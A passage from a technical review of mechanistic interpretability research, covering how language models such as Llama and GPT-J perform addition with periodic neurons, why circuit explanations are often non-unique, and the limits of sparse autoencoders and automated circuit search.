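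Only 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in the layer-18 MLP, accounted for most of that layer's contribution to addition. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent. When only those neurons were kept in that MLP and the rest of the network was left intact, accuracy was 86 percent. Most of the errors were on sums of two large numbers, and Feucht and colleagues think they missed some neurons with long periods.

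The neurons fall into groups by period. For 18 + 4, the outputs of the period-5 group add up to an arrow at the angle for 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The period-20 group's arrow also points to 2, and the period-2 group's arrow points to "even". When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even, probability moved from the right answer to the numbers just above and below it.

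Llama's neurons also have an advantage over those in the small networks, because each one multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, after passing one sum through a nonlinear function. On questions about months, days or hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons had one sum that responded to the starting point and another that responded to the number of steps. The trigonometric identities require products of this kind, though a neuron can multiply two periodic signals without following the identities. On ordinary addition prompts, both sums in every neuron responded to both numbers.

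### The same sum in symbols, words and code

Naganna and colleagues tested whether the heuristic neurons also work outside plain equations. In three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they searched separately for the neurons that mattered for equations, word problems and Python code, and kept those common to all three. Llama-3-8B retained nearly all of its performance on addition when they drew this shared set from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer and replaced the other late MLP neurons with their average activations.

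Naganna and colleagues also studied sums that the model solved in one format and failed in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97 percent of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. Copying activations from the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They infer that the model used the same circuit in the failing format, but in a different state.

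The experiment doesn't fully support that inference. Both runs contained the same two numbers, and the neurons came from the late layers that write the answer, so copying them may insert the finished answer regardless of what went wrong in the failed run. The result shows that these neurons can output the answer in each format, but not that the model normally uses them the same way in the failing format.

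The neurons' roles were also only partly stable across formats. A neuron can match several rules at once, such as a range and a remainder. For addition, 53.9 percent of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, compared with 20 to 25 percent for the other operations. Partial agreement was more common. For addition, the average overlap between a neuron's rules in two formats was 0.83, where 1 means identical rules.

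In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) also found incomplete overlap between circuits. They identified circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for five versions of the addition task, which differed in features such as syntax and complexity, and tested the circuits on one another's problems. In three of the five pairs they compared, each circuit worked for the other version. In each of the other two pairs, only one circuit worked for the other version. They also show that a single circuit can combine two unrelated mechanisms and still preserve the model's behavior on both tasks, so a high score for a shared circuit doesn't establish that the model has one way of adding.

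### Whether the accounts conflict

| Study | Main model | Numbers | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | 0 to 99 | Replace 4,587 neurons' inputs with fitted waves | About 75% of performance with the real inputs |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Up to 1,000 | Keep the circuit, average everything else | 96% of behavior, over four operations |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 to 100 | Keep 28 neurons in one MLP | 86% accuracy, down from 95% |
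| Naganna and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Up to 999 | Keep shared neurons in the late MLPs | Nearly all performance on addition |

These percentages can't be ranked because each test leaves a different part of the model intact. For instance, the 96 percent result shows where the computation happens, but it doesn't show that the rules assigned to the neurons describe it correctly.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two accounts describe the models at different levels. A neuron that fires whenever a sum is even counts as a heuristic on its own. According to Feucht and colleagues, such a neuron belongs to the period-2 group, and the groups for longer periods jointly produce an angle. Simple rules that fit together in this way can therefore implement something like an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the models have Fourier features but regard them as only part of the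 mechanism.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the mechanism is periodic. A neuron that fires for results between 150 and 180 might detect only that range, or it might follow a slow wave, in which case it should also fire for results 100 higher or lower. The test with the 28 neurons doesn't settle the question because it left the other layers intact, and range detectors could be working there. Differences between models and number ranges also matter. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so a helix fitted to numbers below 100 may not describe how it handles 226.

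Like the small network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, the language models use waves with a few periods and process these periods in parallel, in separate groups of neurons. In the small networks the periods varied with the random seed, whereas the language models share periods that suit base 10. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers directly on six-digit addition in base 15, the networks instead learned features for remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15.

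The language models also have a part that tracks the rough size of the sum, which the small networks didn't need. The wrap-around central to the original task is missing, and Llama-3.1-8B can't reliably add modulo 7, 12 or 24 when explicitly asked to. Nobody has shown that any of these models combines a and b by the Clock's multiplication, the most distinctive part of the small-network algorithm.

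### Evidence from training

Nearly all of this work examines only fully trained models, so finding a familiar circuit doesn't show that the model learned it by grokking. Two of the studies tracked addition or its components during training, and both report gradual development.

Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000. The neurons that implemented heuristics in the final model took on those roles gradually. At each checkpoint, these neurons accounted for an average of 79 percent of the total contribution from all neurons that implemented heuristics at that point. Disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every checkpoint. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the heuristics didn't replace an earlier mechanism.

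The experiment is good evidence about the period it covered, but it started at step 23,000 because that was the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic performance. If the model first memorized common sums and then changed its method, the change could have happened before that. The experiment also didn't separate sums that occurred in the training text from sums that didn't, so it can't show whether the model generalized late.

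Fu and colleagues tracked the number embeddings of their 300-million-parameter transformer during pretraining. The strength of the waves and the accuracy of the remainder classifiers both rose smoothly, which they contrast with the sudden change in grokking. This contrast is weaker than it seems, because the circuit that Nanda and colleagues tracked also grew smoothly before held-out accuracy jumped. To detect delayed generalization, Fu and colleagues would have needed to measure accuracy on seen and unseen sums at the same checkpoints.

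The same kind of transformer did grok when trained from scratch on nothing but addition. Sums went up to 999, each number was a single token, and the network saw about 500,000 different problems roughly 1,000 times each. With one optimizer, AdamW, it grokked from one random seed but never generalized from another. Classifiers couldn't predict remainders from the embeddings in any of these runs.

With numbers of up to nine digits, by contrast, the embeddings encoded remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly with both optimizers tested. The tokenizer splits long numbers into blocks of three digits, and each block of the answer obeys

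$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

where $\gamma_i$ is a carry of 0 or 1. The split thus turns ordinary addition into a series of modular additions, which favors features whose periods divide 1,000. In the single-token task nothing wraps around, and the network that grokked it did so without the remainder features that pretrained language models share.

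## Limits of current interpretability methods

Researchers have described different mechanisms of addition for some of the same language models, and each description passed its own causal tests. Rival explanations of group multiplication in much smaller networks also each passed their own causal tests. The analyses may be unfinished, or the tests may be too weak to pick out one explanation, however carefully researchers apply them.

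Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to interpretability, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes a given set of tests.

### Listing the explanations of a very small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that a computer could try every circuit. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. This network has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

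To find circuits, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept those that were always right. They then interpreted these circuits by labelling each neuron with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations and the labels of the neurons feeding into it.

A neuron can fit more than one label. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. If we count anything above 0.25 as "true", the neuron computes OR. If we set the cutoff at 0.75, it computes AND. Both labels fit every input, but they lead to different accounts of what the later neurons do.

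The search found 85 subnetworks with perfect accuracy. They had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels each, which gives about 45,500 explanations of one network.

The researchers also started with an algorithm and looked for its intermediate values inside the network. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both", as "a without b, or b without a", or with many other formulas. To test a proposed location, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 sets of locations that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

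As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit.

These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. If a subnetwork works, adding a harmless connection produces another that works, and the search counts both. XOR is also a simple task, with only four possible inputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A more demanding task rules out more explanations, and modular addition is more demanding than XOR, with 12,769 inputs and 113 possible answers.

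A more complex task doesn't guarantee a unique circuit, though. The researchers trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, searched its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 circuits. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could feed into each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if it has any.

The number of circuits a search finds also depends on how it tests them. Consider an idealized modular-addition network that adds up exact cosines at five frequencies. Each frequency alone gives the right answer the highest score, but only barely. A search for circuits with perfect accuracy would therefore count all 31 non-empty subsets of the frequencies as circuits. A test based on loss would reject the single frequencies, because such a small lead gives the right answer hardly more probability than the next-highest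 answer. Nanda and colleagues used loss and found that deleting any one of their network's five frequencies raised it substantially.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique, as long as it predicts what a network will do or lets someone control it. Physicists accept something similar, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

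Interpretability researchers have argued over distributed alignment search, the method that Feucht and colleagues used to locate addition in Llama. Critics pointed out that its interventions can activate pathways the model doesn't normally use, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders answered, among other things, that the resulting explanations still predict and control behavior.

That answer is reasonable for someone who wants to control a model, but it doesn't help someone who claims that a model replaced memorization with a rule, because that claim is about the mechanism the model normally uses. The claim doesn't require a unique explanation, though. Suppose 50 explanations of an early checkpoint pass the tests and all involve stored answers, while 50 explanations of a late checkpoint pass and all involve waves. The claim would still hold, although nobody could say which explanation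 was right in detail. It would fail if the explanations that passed at either checkpoint included both kinds.

In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. They think it would help more to adopt a stricter standard that requires researchers to account for the parts of the network they leave out.

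### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

In language models, nobody can list every circuit, but a search can look for alternatives. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete the sentence about John and Mary from Miller and colleagues' study, in which the right answer is the name that has occurred only once. They treated the model as about 32,500 connections between attention heads, MLPs, the input and the output, and trained an on/off switch for each connection. After finding one circuit, they searched again with an added penalty for reusing its connections:

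$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{overlap}}$$

The first term rewards correct answers, the second favors few connections, and the third, the penalty for overlap, makes the rest of the model fail without the circuit.

Chen and colleagues found two circuits for the same task in a language model, one with 1,158 connections and the other with 1,289. Each circuit chose the right name every time when everything outside it was set to zero. The two shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of their combined total. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits with accuracies above 91 percent overlapped by between 5 and 11 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that a language model has many mechanisms for the same task and that no single one of them is the circuit for it.

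Their results also allow a less radical conclusion. The two circuits share 96 connections, while random selections of the same sizes would share about 46, yet they describe the overlap as close to chance. When they repeated the search 20 times, 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits, whereas random selections would almost certainly have had none in common. A circuit with only these 11 connections still had an accuracy above 90 percent. Three of them, which form a path from the input through the first MLP and one late attention head to the output, reached 86.7 percent by themselves.

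Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 lowered accuracy to 46.2 percent, slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. If the second circuit were independent, most of it should have kept working, so it evidently depended on some of the 96 connections it shared with the first.

Chen and colleagues argue that even the three-connection path is dispensable. When they divided the sentences by the order of the names, their search found good circuits for each order without the path. With the sentences undivided, however, removing the path from the circuits they had found lowered accuracy to 52.3 percent, and a search that excluded it never got above 80 percent. Dividing the sentences may remove the need for the path by making the task easier. If the right answer is always the first name in the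 sentence, a circuit can copy that name without detecting which name occurs twice.

The search itself may also create some of the variety. Training 32,500 switches to produce correct answers is a form of learning, so it could assemble a circuit that does the task in isolation but GPT-2 doesn't normally use.

Other search methods also gave unstable results. ACDC removes connections one at a time if doing so barely changes the output, and Chen and colleagues got different circuits when they changed the order in which it visited the attention heads of a layer. Another method found different circuits when the sentences were about different people. A method that also trains switches was more consistent under a more demanding test, which left fewer alternatives, as in the modular-addition example. Its least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 34 percent when it had to reproduce the model's probabilities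 for every possible next word, compared with 6 percent when it only had to favor the right name.

### When different circuits are one mechanism

Two circuits can look different on a diagram and still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with D. They built sequences from words in four frequency bands, from rare to very common in the training text, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and extracted 75 circuits in total.

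The models initially seemed to treat rare and common words differently. Circuits from the same frequency band were slightly more similar than circuits from different bands, and in the four larger models, rarer words had larger circuits. A researcher who extracted one circuit per band might have reported separate mechanisms.

To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections shared by all five conditions and added those found only in one band's circuits. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the other bands gained 81 to 97 percent as much as the original band. Copying the internal state from a sequence of one band into a sequence of another also worked at least 94 percent of the time in the four larger models. The researchers call this phantom specialization.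 They suspect that the models contain several interchangeable routes and that small differences in the input determine which ones the search keeps.

Much of the variation was noise. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of the connections appeared in all three circuits extracted from the same band, yet these circuits worked equally well on one another's data.

A negative result like this is convincing only if the method could have found a real difference. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules. After one cue, the network had to copy an answer from earlier in the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and recall the answer from a memorized table. In six networks, direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other in these networks, so the procedure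 can distinguish copying from recall when the two are separate. However, the networks had only four layers and were selected because the ablations showed a clear separation.

The study also found one real effect of word frequency. The models' final answers emerged in later layers for rare words than for common ones, even though the same circuit handled both. A model can therefore process rarer words differently without a separate mechanism for them. This is relevant to the grammar study by Muckatira and colleagues, in which phrases that occurred in the training text were learned first.

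### When one circuit is several mechanisms

A circuit extracted from a mixture of tasks can look like a single mechanism when it actually combines separate ones. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with prompts that list which object is in which box and then ask what one of the boxes contains. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit extracted from addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with the circuit's components removed. The circuit for box questions scored 0.12 on addition. But a circuit extracted from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, and nearly all of its connections also appeared in at least one of the separate circuits.

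A single task can contain such a mixture by accident. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 versions of four tasks, extracted circuits for them from three language models, and tested 136 pairs of versions. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other version. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

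The 86 one-way results are hard to interpret. A circuit counted as failing if it fell short by more than the estimated noise, so some of the failures may be slight. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found one-way differences where their other tests pointed to a single mechanism. In their largest model, circuits from rarer words reached 92 percent accuracy on common words, but circuits from common words reached only 72 percent on rarer ones, apparently because the common-word circuits were smaller. The 7 pairs that failed in both directions are much better evidence of distinct mechanisms.

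The amount of overlap between circuits is a poor guide to whether they do the same thing:

| Circuits compared | Overlap | Do they carry out the same task or transfer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two circuits for one GPT-2 task, Chen and colleagues | 4% | Both perfect on it |
| Copying and recall in small transformers, Bayat Makou and colleagues | 21% | No transfer |
| Copying rare and common words in Pythia-1.4B, Bayat Makou and colleagues | 37% | Transfer almost completely |
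| Versions of one task that failed both ways, Rai and colleagues | 45% (median) | Neither works for the other |

If a circuit search returns different connections at two checkpoints in pretraining, the model's mechanism may have changed, or the search may have picked another route through the same mechanism. The difference alone is therefore not reasonable evidence of a change. Researchers would need to extract circuits several times at each checkpoint to measure the noise. They could then test each circuit on examples the model has seen and examples it hasn't. If early circuits for seen examples fail on unseen ones and later circuits work on both, that would be reasonable evidence that the mechanism changed.

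### Sparse autoencoders

Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs are coarse because a single component can have several unrelated functions. A single neuron can too, since networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover those directions. Barez and colleagues date the use of sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters to about mid-2024.

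A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on another network's activations. In its basic form, it turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from the list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Training minimizes

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second makes the autoencoder use few features at a time. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, and researchers fix its length so that the autoencoder can't lower the penalty by making the directions longer. They then look at the inputs that activate a feature and try to work out what it represents.

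Barez and colleagues list several problems with the features that autoencoders learn. Some features never activate, and some duplicate others. Features can also split, so a small autoencoder may have one feature for punctuation where a larger one has separate features for commas, colons and full stops. Neither is obviously the right level of detail.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "snake" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and its activation for the word "snake" is their sum. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction has a penalty proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that points along the sum can reconstruct the same activation with a penalty proportional to √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favors the single feature, and the "starts with S" feature doesn't activate on "snake", although it activates on most other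 words that start with S. A researcher who trusted the label "starts with S" would wrongly conclude that the model didn't represent the first letter of "snake".

Features also differ between autoencoders trained on the same model from different random seeds. This is another instance of the identifiability problem, and it complicates the study of training. To follow a feature across checkpoints, a researcher has to train a new autoencoder for each checkpoint or use one autoencoder for all of them. If each checkpoint has its own autoencoder, a feature may seem to emerge only because the new autoencoder divided the activations differently. A single autoencoder may miss features at checkpoints it wasn't trained on.

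The reconstruction is also imperfect. Researchers can discard the error, x − x̂, and study a model that behaves somewhat differently from the original. Or they can add it back, which preserves the behavior but leaves part of the computation unexplained.

Circuits made of such features may be less ambiguous than circuits made of whole components, but Bayat Makou and colleagues consider this an open question. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, said in July 2025 that he considered sparse autoencoders overrated.

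### What made modular addition easier

The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed had few of these problems. It performed only one task, so an analysis could not mix together unrelated mechanisms. The researchers could test every input, so the circuit they found did not depend on which examples they chose.

They also had a natural set of features in the sines and cosines that describe rotation. The Fourier transform is fixed in advance, so it gives the same features on every run, and it leaves no reconstruction error. Nobody knows of a comparable transform for grammar or for facts about people. Researchers who study those have to learn the features from the model's activations. Sparse autoencoders do this, but their features can vary between runs, and they leave some reconstruction error.

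Some ambiguity remained despite these advantages. The dispute over the Clock and the Pizza showed that the Fourier basis reveals which frequencies a network uses but not how it combines a with b.

### Scoring an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that the field needs a standard framework for evaluating mechanistic claims. Bayat Makou and colleagues use four common measures: faithfulness, sufficiency, necessity and minimality, which is the share of the model's connections that the circuit contains. They add transfer, which tests whether the circuit still works when the inputs change.

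The table applies similar tests to two results, the modular-addition network and the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test | Modular addition | 28 neurons in Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match with the original | Five cosines explain 95% of the variance in the logits | Neurons supply most of one MLP's contribution to addition |
| Sufficiency | Loss stays near zero with only the cosines | 86% accuracy, with the other layers intact |
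| Necessity | Loss rises to 5.27 without the waves | Accuracy falls from 95 to 24% |
| Minimality | 10 of 512 dimensions of neuron activity | About 0.2% of one MLP's neurons |
| Transfer | Same algorithm in four other seeds, at other frequencies | Same neurons used for months, weekdays and hours |

Both results score well on necessity and minimality, but the Llama result explains much less of the model. Its sufficiency test left every other layer in place, and those layers had to bring the two numbers together and turn the sum into an answer. An explanation can also score well on all five tests even if it leaves out how a component produces its output. The modular-addition analysis, for example, treats the MLP's nonlinear step as a black box, and the scores don't reveal this gap.

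A circuit's score can also depend on which connections researchers keep when they test it. They can keep only the connections they selected, or they can keep every outgoing connection of each component that has at least one in the selected set. Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the connections common to all their conditions both ways. Accuracy ranged from 12 to 62 percent with the stricter method and from 51 to 99 percent with the looser one. The gap was widest in the largest model, at 85 percentage points. They report that most circuit studies use the looser method.

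### Complete understanding or useful results

Researchers disagree about how much these limits matter, partly because they want different things from interpretability. The most ambitious goal is to reverse engineer a network completely. Nanda and colleagues presented their paper as showing that this is possible. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda said the field's core question is whether researchers can understand a single checkpoint, even if it takes a lot of time and effort. His own work supports this view, because he first tried to understand the finished network, and the account of its training followed from that.

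Nanda has since qualified the claim. He is still proud of the paper and thinks its main contribution was to prove that researchers can recover a complicated and unexpected algorithm from a trained network. But he has written that people often overrate the paper and take too much interest in the particular algorithm and the explanation of grokking. He points out that a small model and a clean task made interpretability unusually easy, and that his team didn't fully understand some details of even this network. By July 2025 he had moved away from the hope of fully reverse engineering AI models.

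Barez and colleagues contrast the ambitious program with a pragmatic one, which judges methods by how well they do on measurable tasks. Its main advantage is that researchers can see when a method fails without first agreeing on what the model's true features are. For example, they can see that a sparse autoencoder detects some behavior less reliably than a simple classifier does. The pragmatic program also doesn't need explanations to be unique. But it can't settle whether a model has replaced memorization with a rule, because a method may steer or monitor a model well even if the explanation behind it is wrong.

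Other researchers study how structure forms during training. Nanda conceded in the AXRP interview that this may be necessary to explain parts of a network that were useful early on but became redundant once a later algorithm formed. The accompanying circles that Zhong and colleagues found are a plausible example, because they mattered more early in training. An analysis of only the last checkpoint would have found them still present but contributing almost nothing. This approach still depends on methods for interpreting individual checkpoints, so it has the same instability.

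Skeptics argue that the ambitious program can't succeed even in principle. Méloux and colleagues cite results showing that some basic questions about circuits are computationally intractable, and they consider it possible that the evidence will never determine a unique mechanism. However, intractability results usually concern the hardest cases, so they are weak evidence about the networks that training produces. The modular-addition network turned out to be much more orderly than it had to be. Whether large language models are similarly orderly is an empirical question. The circuits found so far are unstable, which is some evidence that the models aren't orderly in this way, or that researchers are describing them in the wrong units.

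### Automating the search

Nanda and colleagues analyzed their network largely by hand, which isn't feasible for thousands of circuits in a large model. Methods such as ACDC automate the search for a circuit's location, but they trade speed against quality. Faster methods, such as EAP-IG, use gradients to estimate the importance of all connections at once. In the Pythia models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2 to 15 percent of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99 percent. But the complete set of ACDC extractions took about 736 hours of GPU time, for one simple task in models that are very small by current standards.

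Repeating the search reduces the noise. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping only the connections that most runs selected raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. But repetition also multiplies the compute needed, and a study of pretraining would need the repeated searches at every checkpoint.

To keep a search from merging several mechanisms, Rai and colleagues first group examples by which connections seem to matter for each one, then extract a circuit for each group. The grouping separated addition problems from other tasks without using task labels. It also separated the two versions in all seven pairs where neither version's circuit had worked for the other. The resulting circuits were clearly divided in four of those pairs, compared with two under random grouping. In less extreme cases, the method did not consistently outperform random grouping. Applied to a pretraining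 checkpoint, it might separate examples that a model answers from memory from those it answers by rule, but nobody has tried this.

All these methods find where a computation happens, but a person still has to work out what it is. Some researchers hope to automate that step too, using AI systems. Barez and colleagues discuss guardrails for such automation and ways to combine it with human analysis. Like a human, an AI system could produce thousands of explanations that pass the tests, as the search through the XOR network did, without being able to tell which is right.

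### Training networks that are easier to read

Researchers can train networks to be easier to interpret instead of improving the analysis. Barez and colleagues survey several ways to do this. One is weight-sparse training, which forces most of a network's weights to be zero. Each neuron then has few connections, so there are fewer possible circuits and each one is easier to trace.

The explanation of the sparse network may not apply to an ordinary model trained on the same data, because the ordinary model may solve the task in another way, just as changing the attention or the width can move a network from the Clock algorithm toward the Pizza algorithm. A laboratory would also have to train both the sparse model and the one it wants to understand, or accept the sparse model as a replacement.

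None of Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked when trained with a penalty that favors few nonzero weights. This penalty isn't the same as weight-sparse training, but both encourage sparsity. The networks that are easiest to interpret may therefore be ones in which the generalizing circuit never forms, or forms without the delay that researchers wanted to explain.
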